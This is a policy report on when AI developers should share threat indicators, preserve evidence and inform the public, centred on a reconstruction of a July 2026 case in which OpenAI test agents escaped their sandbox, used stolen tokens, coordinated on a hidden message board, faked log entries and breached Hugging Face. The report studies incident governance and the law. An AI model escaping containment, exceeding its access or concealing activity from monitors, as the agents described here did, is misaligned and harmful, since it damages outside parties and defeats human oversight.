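# Agreed Thresholds for Sharing Threat Intelligence, Preserving Evidence and Informing the Public in AI Incidents

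## What has to be agreed before an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, is compromised by an attacker, or acts outside its authorised limits, with effects that need a response. The company that developed the system must then make three decisions, usually quickly. The first is whether to share the data that would let others spot the same threat. The second is which records to preserve, because computer systems routinely delete old logs and the people repairing them wipe machines. The third is when to inform the public and how much to say. OpenAI faced all three in July 2026, after agents it was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A developer can make these decisions during the incident or write down beforehand which events will lead to which action.

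Suppose a fraudster uses a developer's model to write e-mails in the name of a hospital. If the e-mails go out and patients lose money, that is an AI incident. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, as when the developer closes the account before any e-mails are sent. The account name and the network address behind it are indicators, which are pieces of data that help others detect the same threat. Threat intelligence combines indicators with an analysis of who the fraudster is and how they operate. A trigger is a kind of event that starts an agreed action once someone observes it. In this case, it might be a request for e-mails that impersonate a hospital. The threshold is the level of severity, scale or confidence at which the trigger takes effect, such as twenty of these requests from one account in an hour.

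Triggers are easier to write than thresholds. Tech Policy Press (2024) described a response framework from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, in which companies study likely threats and then choose their triggers. Its examples are unusual patterns of use and outside reports of misuse. Both are sensible, but neither includes a threshold, so the engineer on duty still has to judge how unusual the activity must be to require a response.

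### Whether an incident needs actual harm

Definitions of "AI incident" differ on whether harm must have occurred. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, requires that it has. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an incident as an event that leads directly or indirectly to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to one of these is an "AI hazard".

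*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares this wording with the alternatives. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" also rests mainly on harm that has already happened. Two archives go further: the public AI Incident Database includes "near harm" events, and AIAAIC includes events that potentially cause harm. Under California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models, most categories of incident require death, injury or some other realised harm. One category, which covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert controls, requires only a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

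Counting only realised harm excludes more than a third of the entries in the OECD's monitor of news coverage, which held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of corporate disclosures, kept a record only if harm had occurred. That definition is reasonable for a researcher who wants to know what AI has done to people, but it suits a company's emergency plan much less well because the plan would start only after the damage.

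Computer security has long defined incidents more broadly. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), a guide for organisations of all kinds from the US standards institute NIST, counts as an incident anything that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" information or a system, as well as any violation of security policy. An AI agent that opens files without permission meets this definition even if no one is harmed. The two approaches reflect different concerns. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes safety work as protecting outsiders from the AI system, and security work as protecting the AI system from malicious outsiders. Agents that attack a third party from inside their developer's own network blur this distinction, and OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report on the breach that such behaviour does not always fit the usual safety or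 security categories.

Waiting for harm is also impractical because the developer may never see any. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points to events such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a model's help with a weapon. The developer can observe the event, but any injury happens somewhere else, perhaps months later. A wide definition of "incident" inside the company, with higher thresholds for each kind of outside action, deals with this better than a narrow definition.

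### Sharing, reporting and response

"Telling someone" covers several different acts, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as one. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI; they have had a voluntary sharing agreement since March 2025. In May 2026 it published a brief that separates three activities. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) compares them along four dimensions:

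| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set window | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among many parties | One way, typically from industry to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
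| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

Information sharing is usually voluntary and depends on trust, while incident reporting is usually a legal duty triggered by a defined event. The Forum argues that near misses, anomalies and early warning signs mostly belong in the voluntary channel, because companies will stop volunteering odd signals if a law makes every one reportable. It also warns against sharing arrangements that create a reporting duty by accident, because participants would then say less. The argument is plausible, but readers should discount it a little because it comes from the companies that would carry the reporting duties.

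The Forum's scheme covers only two of the three decisions. Passing on indicators is information sharing and freezing records is part of response, but no column covers speaking to the public. Someone who drafts a protocol from the Forum's headings alone could therefore leave out who talks to journalists. NIST's guide instead lists four kinds of communication: coordination among those handling the incident, formal notification of affected people and regulators, public communication, and voluntary sharing of threat information. A warning to an affected party, meaning an outside person or organisation whose systems or data the incident touched, also fits NIST's list better, because it is more urgent than collective learning and does not go to an authority.

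### The case for deciding in advance

The most obvious reason to agree thresholds in advance is time. Jeff Brown, a security practitioner quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), estimates that the agents in that breach went from one compromised machine to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. A company that first has to convene its lawyers to decide what counts as an incident can lose most of that time. IANS, a security advisory firm, recommends that companies set clear thresholds for unauthorised access, scanning, use of credentials and attempts to get round controls, and attach an action to each. NIST says only that responders *may* choose containment steps faster and more easily if they already have criteria. Both statements are practitioners' advice rather than measured results.

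Uncertainty makes the shortage of time worse. Early in an incident, the people in charge often do not know whether an attack is under way, who is behind it, or even whether their own organisation is the victim or the source. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data, and three days later found evidence that its own agents were the intruders. Certainty takes a long time to reach in such conditions, but a threshold set in terms of confidence ("we tell the other company once we think it more likely than not that our system touched theirs") at least gives people permission to act on the evidence they have.

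Companies also have reasons to withhold information. The Forum lists fear of regulatory penalties, of losing ground to competitors, and of legal liability. These fears are strongest just after something has gone wrong, when other people most need the information. Before an incident, no developer knows whether it will be the one with embarrassing facts or the one in need of a warning, and NIST observes that the same attacks tend to hit several organisations at once. Most firms would therefore benefit from a rule that everyone shares, although once an incident has begun, the firm that holds the facts would benefit more from an exception.

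The temptation remains under a written commitment, but giving in to it becomes visible because someone has to depart from a document that colleagues, directors or partner companies have read. The commitment is of little use if nobody outside the response team knows the threshold or can find out whether an event crossed it.

### The case against rigid rules

Rules cover only the incidents their writers could imagine. NIST acknowledges that no organisation can have detailed procedures for every situation and suggests writing them for the most common ones. This advice is of limited help with AI, where the memorable incidents have been uncommon.

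Gomez and colleagues built an escalation framework of eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, then tested it on ten documented incidents, with variations. It classed five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". One discard was a military targeting case, which existing rules exclude, but the other two were an alleged plot to use the poison ricin and a case in which a credible warning sign had never reached the right people. The framework worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause. It worked poorly on harm that builds up in small amounts, such as psychological harm among a chatbot's users, where no single conversation crosses a threshold. Ten cases judged by the framework's own designers cannot give an error rate, but they do show that gaps can remain in rules written carefully by people who were looking for them.

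Companies that would rather not report incidents can also use an exact threshold to work out how much they can leave unreported. Gomez and colleagues give the example of SB 53, which sets its thresholds at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm falls below both. A company can also stay under a threshold by treating one campaign of misuse as thirty minor incidents. The EU's rules for financial firms, known as DORA, prevent this by making firms add up related incidents with the same root cause, but Gomez and colleagues find no such provision in SB 53. Vague wording doesn't solve the problem either, because the Forum expects each company to interpret an open-ended definition in its own way.

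The last objection concerns reports that go out too soon. The Forum argues that setting deadlines as if companies had already found the root cause leads to unreliable reports or an impossible workload, and that defining reportable events too broadly buries serious reports among trivial ones. This is a good argument against demanding explanations early, but a weaker one against early notice, because a company can report that something has happened before it knows why. OpenAI did roughly this in its first public statement on the breach, which offered preliminary findings to help defenders while the investigation continued.

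Most of these objections apply to rules that try to settle the outcome, and have less force against a rule for what to do when nobody is sure. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes such a rule, which OpenAI adopted after the breach. When one of the most severe alerts comes in, responders should pause the activity concerned unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They don't have to classify or understand the event, so its novelty matters less, and delay no longer favours continuing the activity. The rule covers pausing, not disclosure, but the same form would work for warning an affected party. The warning would go out by a fixed hour unless a named person recorded a reason not to send it.

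### How the decisions affect one another

A protocol that treats the three decisions separately will run into trouble, because each one changes what is still possible for the others.

Containment, the work of stopping an incident from spreading, can destroy evidence. Portland State University's *Incident Response*, a teaching text, calls this the most common mistake in the field. Switching off a compromised machine to stop the damage erases its working memory, including the running processes, network connections and encryption keys. It is better to isolate the machine from the network, copy the data that will vanish soonest, and only then clean up. When OpenAI rebuilt an internal software server in early July, the rebuild incidentally cleared the message board that the company's agents had improvised there, but the company had preserved the old server's storage when it took the server offline.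 Otherwise, investigators would have had less to study and the company would have had fewer indicators to share.

Responders sometimes delay containment and let an intruder continue under observation to gather more evidence. NIST warns that this can be dangerous because the attacker may gain further access or reach other systems, and it advises consulting the legal department first. For an affected party whose data is being stolen in the meantime, the extra evidence is not worth the delay.

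Sharing threat intelligence puts pressure on an organisation to make a public statement sooner, because any recipient of an indicator might talk to a reporter. NIST notes that the media sometimes learn of incidents from sources other than the organisation's press office. A developer that plans to warn six other companies on Monday therefore needs a public statement drafted by then, even if it hopes not to use it until Friday.

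A public notice can spoil the investigation. *Containment Strategies*, a course text, cautions that abrupt action can alert sophisticated adversaries, who then destroy evidence. A press release that names the account they were using would do the same. This is a reason to copy the records before publishing anything, but not to wait until the investigation is over, because people need the notice in time to protect themselves.

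Someone therefore needs the authority to decide together when to share threat intelligence, preserve evidence and inform the public. OpenAI's planned protocol will specify who may pause activity, isolate systems, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve a restart. The published list of those decisions does not include preserving records or making public statements.

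## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach: who knew what, and when

For most of July 2026, nobody fully understood how OpenAI's agents had left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's production systems. Some people at OpenAI had seen odd behaviour since late May, and Hugging Face had found an intruder it could not identify. The two companies connected these observations only during an exchange about stolen credentials.

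Most of the exact dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, which outsiders have only partly reviewed. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis but limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). That period covers the attack itself but not the early warnings or the days in which the companies worked out what had happened, so the evidence on who knew what comes largely from OpenAI's own account.

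### Signs inside OpenAI in May and June

On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent in a training run a task that it could not complete without internet access. The agent tried to get access and failed. On 12 May, another agent left a note on an internal software server asking whether anyone had a file it needed, and other agents began to find such notes and add their own. On 13 May, an agent searched Hugging Face's website for the same file, using a user's access token (a string that works like a password) already exposed on the public internet. By 26 May, agents had internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.

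OpenAI pieced most of this together afterwards, but around 26 May an internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI has not said which team, whom it told, or whether it checked which sites the agents had reached. One was Hugging Face, where agents used six exposed user tokens on 26 May to create a repository, and then set up a small application. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July breach. Even so, its agents were using Hugging Face customers' credentials, which would have been reason enough to call the company, 46 days before agents first got into its production systems.

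A second group of employees found the problem on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research environment. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit security flaws. They also found that the agents were using the software server as a message board and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Agents had gained administrator access to the server the evening before, but OpenAI describes its responders finding evidence of this only on 5 July.

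Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that investigators counted roughly 1,200 agents. A handful considered alerting OpenAI to the unauthorised coordination, but none of the agents did.

### The outage of 4 July

Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server and it stopped working. The next day responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other changes, concluded that the agents had taken control of the server, and took it offline. A day later, on 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about the vulnerability. This is the first notice to an outside party in OpenAI's chronology.

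Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the public internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online.

OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not, at this point, know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. But its responders had identified the board on 27 June, and another team had seen it in use a month earlier.

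JFrog probably heard so quickly because security teams have long told vendors about flaws in their products. There was no comparable custom of reporting that agents were passing notes to one another.

### Hugging Face's notice of 16 July

Hugging Face eventually traced the attacker's actions from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, in a reconstruction quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. The accounts are compatible because Hugging Face also counted the earlier stage, when the agents were moving through other parties' systems. About 12,700 of the roughly 17,600 actions it recovered took place on 11–13 July, according to the daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

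It is less clear when Hugging Face noticed the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says only that the company detected it "earlier this week", which means Monday 13 July at the earliest. The agents had entered on a Saturday, so they had at least two days before they were detected. The company's list of repairs included alerts that reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend cover had been a weakness.

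By 16 July Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion and had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It had found no tampering with the public models and datasets that users download. It did not know which AI model the agents used, and it was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data. It disclosed the breach anyway and advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity.

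The notice prompted OpenAI to get in touch, but only as a customer asking about its own data. Sources disagree on the date of this inquiry. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, places it on 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. OpenAI's later report gives 17 July, which is probably right because the report is the more considered document.

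Both companies may already have held evidence of the link. OpenAI had the agents' activity on its systems, and the name of OpenAI's server turned up in Hugging Face's investigation sometime before the evening of 20 July. Neither company has said whether Hugging Face's staff had noticed the name by the 17th. A customer's routine question would have given them little reason to look for it.

### From the alert of 19 July to the statement of 21 July

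At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert. The unusual activity was on OpenAI's own infrastructure and was separate from the events that had led to the Hugging Face breach. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the test runs at 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours after the alert. They still had no indication that the intruder at Hugging Face had come from OpenAI.

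The next day, OpenAI's responders found credentials for Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own breach, and that its investigation had also found OpenAI's server and the same outside account. OpenAI learned from this reply that it was probably the source of the breach, and it told Hugging Face so the same day.

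On 21 July OpenAI (2026) publicly attributed the breach to its own models. It credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the intrusion, and added that OpenAI's security team had discovered "this anomalous activity internally". Judging by the August report, that second claim gives OpenAI too much credit. The team had discovered other activity from the same family of tests, and needed information from Hugging Face to connect it to the breach.

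*OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the agent had been loose for a week before OpenAI noticed. The timestamps that OpenAI published a month later show a longer gap of 11 days, from the renewed internet access on 8 July to the alert on 19 July.

### What came out afterwards

Hugging Face published its reconstruction on 27 July, 11 days after its first notice. It matched the agents' own logs, which came from an outside system, against its own records. On 28 July, OpenAI named JFrog's product as the software involved and disclosed that the agents had also used accounts on four other services.

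The earlier incidents inside OpenAI became public only on 5 August, a month after the outage, when a Black Hat talk described the message board, the internet access in May and the compromised server. Willison's timeline of the talk does not include the 27 June alert or the team that saw forbidden internet access in May. Both appear in the August report, in which OpenAI acknowledged that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. The report matters for judging the company's conduct because it says employees had seen some of what the agents did in May and June.

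The last addition came in September, when Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over the accounts of two Hugging Face users. By 13 May the agents were sending files in an odd format from these accounts to Hugging Face's servers. Reuters reported this on 16 September. In Claims Journal's version of the report, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), he and other researchers said the activity resembled an attempt to map or test Hugging Face's network. They found no sign that it had succeeded, and neither they nor OpenAI found evidence that it was part of the July breach.

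OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but it had disclosed only part of it. The August report describes an agent using one exposed token to look for a file, and does not mention the files sent to Hugging Face's servers. It also gives 26 May as the date of the earliest confirmed file that agents wrote to an outside platform. If Wiedermann-Moeller's evidence is sound, that date is probably 13 days too late. Two outside experts who reviewed his findings, one from the security firm SentinelOne, thought the activity matched what was known of OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face did not respond to Reuters.

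Wiedermann-Moeller argues that catching the probing in May could have prevented the July breach, which is possible but can't be shown. The July agents ran largely on a different model, which OpenAI began training on 11 June according to Willison's timeline. To prevent the breach, a response in May would have had to block access to the message board and the internet for later models too. OpenAI's July fix lasted less than two days, even though OpenAI had much more evidence by then.

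### The delays in days

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI team sees forbidden internet access (about 26 May) | Alert that started OpenAI's response (19 July) | about 54 |
| On-call staff let the test continue (27 June) | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems (11 July) | 14 |
| OpenAI finds its server compromised (5 July) | OpenAI tells JFrog (6 July) | 1 |
| Agents regain internet access (8 July) | Alert at OpenAI (19 July) | 11 |
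| Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems (11 July) | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible (20 July) | 9 |
| Hugging Face detects the intrusion (13 July at the earliest) | Hugging Face's public notice (16 July) | at most 3 |
| Hugging Face's public notice (16 July) | The companies find the link (20 July) | 4 |
| The companies find the link (20 July) | OpenAI's public statement (21 July) | 1 |
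| OpenAI's public statement (21 July) | OpenAI's technical report (26 August) | 36 |
| Agents probe Hugging Face (13 May) | Reuters reports it (16 September) | 126 |

Once OpenAI had confirmed a problem that concerned another company, it notified that company quickly. It took a day to notify JFrog and only hours to notify Hugging Face on 20 July. Most of the delay came earlier, when employees had evidence of misbehaving agents but did not treat it as something anyone outside OpenAI needed to know. A rule that measured only the time from confirmation to notice would make OpenAI's July response look good, because it would leave out most of the 23 days between the June alert and the call to Hugging Face.

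The 36-day wait for the technical report is easier to defend, since OpenAI had already published its preliminary findings and was updating them. But because of the wait, Hugging Face's customers and everyone else spent July believing that the events had begun that month.

### Authorities and other affected parties

Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it had reported the incident to law enforcement agencies, but did not name them or say when it had reported it. According to *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*, a summary of the Reuters reporting by the security company Gridinsoft, Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI had recognised the agent as its own. Combs (2026) reported on 23 July, in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, that the FBI had declined to comment.

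In its July statement and August report, OpenAI mentions outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike and briefings to its board-level safety committee, but names no police force, regulator or other government body that it informed. It is not publicly known whether it informed one privately.

OpenAI notified JFrog at least twice. After the 6 July notice, the agents found more flaws in the same software, and OpenAI said on 21 July that it had disclosed the one they used to escape. A week later, Willison (2026) noted in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog's release notes listed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

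The record is less complete for the four other services. On 28 July OpenAI wrote that it would "continue to notify service owners directly", which implies that it had begun, but it gave no dates. The agents had used one of the four accounts to relay traffic and another to store data, and had only read from the other two. The August report describes only two outside services in any detail. OpenAI calls one of them "Organization 1". The other is Modal, a cloud computing company, which confirmed that the agents had not compromised its platform. The agents had broken into a customer's application on Modal, though, and OpenAI does not say whether or when that customer heard about it.

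Hugging Face's users are affected parties as well. On 16 July the company promised to contact any of them directly as required, but the documents that set out the chronology contain no count of those notices. Accounts of what the agents took differ. According to SANS's *SEC536*, a security course description, Hugging Face said that no user data was taken, but OpenAI describes an agent downloading a 731 MB private file from a user's account on 12 July. The two companies may mean different things by user data, or Hugging Face may have made its statement before it knew about the file.

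OpenAI could not have notified some affected parties because it did not know about them. Outside researchers have since linked its agents to activity on a dormant German wiki and on RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. Two people familiar with the RubyGems case told Reuters that OpenAI's employees realised their AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had found the activity.

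## Reporting duties that already apply by law

A voluntary threshold for disclosing an AI incident should take effect earlier than the legal duties and cover more kinds of event, or it adds nothing to what the company must already do. As of December 2026, few laws require a developer to report an AI incident as such. Most of these laws apply only if someone was harmed, and the reports go to an authority, which may not tell the people affected.

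| Duty | Triggering event | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" with a frontier model | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | "Critical safety incident" | 72 hours from determining that one occurred | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
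| EU AI Act, Article 73 | "Serious incident" with a high-risk AI system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | Original start date 2 August 2026; the European Commission proposed a delay |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the Code of Practice | "Serious incident" with a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Duty applies since August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers date from August 2026 |

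### California and New York

SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), any of these is a critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
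- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

The definition of "catastrophic risk" includes the 50-casualty and $1 billion thresholds and also requires one of three causes: a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. All the harm must come from a single incident.

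The developer's report is short. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the company was using the model internally. The developer can amend it later. Members of the public can also file reports through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The statute exempts these reports from public-records requests and provides only for an anonymised annual summary, the first due on 1 January 2027.

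SB 53 also requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework describing how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and to comply with it. A company that writes a lower threshold for warning others into that framework may turn a voluntary promise into a legal obligation. This could discourage ambitious promises, but it also gives outsiders a reason to believe the ones companies make.

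New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature's amendment to it became law on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. The amended Act resembles California's SB 53, but a law-firm briefing, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, identifies the 72-hour reporting deadline as a difference. According to the governor's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. A developer that takes three weeks to make that determination could therefore report later than one in California that uses the full 15 days SB 53 allows after discovery. An internal protocol should set its own deadline for making the determination.

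### The European Union and China

Article 73 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those used to select staff or run critical infrastructure. Providers must report an incident once they have established a causal link between it and their system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The first report may be incomplete. Until they have informed the authorities, providers may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later investigation of the cause.

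In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the latest for most systems, and August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. A developer should check which start date is in force before treating Article 73 as binding.

General-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" come under Article 55 instead. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but Article 55 also binds developers who don't sign.

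Under the Code, the first report is due within:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, summarises the follow-up duties as updates every four weeks, a final report within 60 days of resolution, and records kept for at least five years. Signatories must also look for incidents in outside sources, including media reports and research papers, and give third parties a clear way to report them. In late 2025 the institute found no serious-incident reporting framework at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The companies may have had internal frameworks,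 and OpenAI told the institute that its incident plans included escalation thresholds.

The Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Gomez and colleagues conclude that all four require harm to have happened, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. They also point out that developers have no measurable definition of "serious" harm to health. The Code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches doesn't clearly match any of the four results, so a hack that injures nobody is open to dispute.

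The duties under Chinese law mostly concern content. According to the Future of Life Institute, rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI to remove unlawful output, retrain or adjust the model where necessary, and report both the incident and any misuse by users. Separate rules on synthetic media require providers to keep records and report promptly to the internet regulator. These rules would apply much more readily to a chatbot that produced banned material than to an agent that escaped from a test.

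### General duties that an AI incident can set off

An AI incident may also be a data breach or a cyberattack, and older laws then apply whether or not AI caused it.

| Duty | Triggering event | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | Breach of personal data, unless unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours from awareness; people at high risk without undue delay | Data protection authority; the people concerned | In force; the Commission proposed 96 hours and a higher threshold in 2025 |
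| NIS2, Article 23 | Significant incident at an essential or important entity | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later | National response team or authority | Applies through national laws |
| US securities rule, Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Cybersecurity incident that a listed company finds material | Four business days from that finding | Securities and Exchange Commission, in a public filing | In force since December 2023 |
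| CIRCIA (2022) | Substantial cyber incident at a critical-infrastructure entity | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 after a ransom payment | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Awaiting a settled definition in June 2026 |

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that four years after Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), nobody had settled which incidents companies must report. It predicts similar trouble defining "critical safety incident".

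These four duties fall mainly on the organisation whose systems or data the incident compromised. They may therefore not require a developer whose agents break into another company to report the breach, even if only the developer knows about it.

### Testing the July breach

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

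Snow was almost certainly right about three of the four categories. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but the loss-of-control category also requires a death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported one. The weights category has the same requirement, so it does not apply either, whatever the agents copied. An unsupervised cyberattack fits the conduct described in the definition of catastrophic risk, but the known damage was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion. None of these results depends on whether the agents were taking a test.

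The deception category is harder to apply. It requires no injury, and it is the only category with an exception for evaluations. That exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, though KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. ExploitGym tested hacking skill, so any attempt to hide activity from OpenAI arguably falls outside the exception.

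Mission Local cites some evidence of hiding: METR found that agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. If the agents did this to defeat OpenAI's monitoring, the dispute would depend on whether their conduct demonstrated "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and SB 53 gives no way to measure that. METR's report came out in late August, after Snow had spoken. The Office later told Mission Local that the legislature did not mean SB 53 to cover every hack linked to an AI developer, which is true but doesn't address the deception category.

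If the category did apply, the deadline would depend on the date of discovery. If discovery was on 5 July, when responders concluded that agents had taken control of an internal server, the report was due on 20 July. If discovery was on 20 July, when OpenAI learned that it was probably the source of the breach, the report was due on 4 August. OpenAI's blog post of 21 July would not have met the duty, because it was not a report to the Office.

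Article 73 of the EU AI Act did not apply to the breach. The breach happened before even the article's original start date, and the agents involved were taking an internal hacking test, so they were not a high-risk system on the market.

The Code comes closer to requiring a report. OpenAI signed it in 2025, and a cyberattack on another company's production systems looks like a "serious cybersecurity breach". If it is, the first report was due on 25 July, five days after OpenAI recognised its models' involvement. Nobody would need to have been injured, but OpenAI could reply that the Act's definition of a serious incident still requires harm.

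OpenAI could also argue that the activity was testing. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on models before they reach the market. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model, so the exclusion might cover part of the activity. But it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Although nobody had planned a real-world test, the agents were by then attacking real companies, so reporting would have been the cautious course.

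It is not publicly known whether OpenAI did so. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, without naming them.

### What the duties leave out

Near misses are the largest gap in these duties. Under SB 53, a developer that discovers the theft of its model's weights does not have to report it unless someone is hurt, and by then the thief may have had the weights for months. A developer also does not have to report a model that escapes its test environment without doing damage, unless the incident falls under the deception category.

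California sued OpenAI on 16 November under its law on unfair and unlawful business practices. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint does not establish how serious these events were, but the suit shows that a company can face legal action over an incident that state officials said it had no duty to report.

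Existing law partly covers dangerous capabilities that a developer discovers before they cause harm. SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and to publish summaries of risk assessments when they release a model. Neither requirement is fast enough to serve as a warning. If a developer finds in the first week of a quarter that its model can break out of a common type of test environment, it could wait almost three months to tell the state, and other developers might never hear about it.

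If a developer's agents attack another company, neither SB 53 nor Article 73 requires the developer to warn that company. OpenAI could have complied with both without telling Hugging Face where the intruder had come from.

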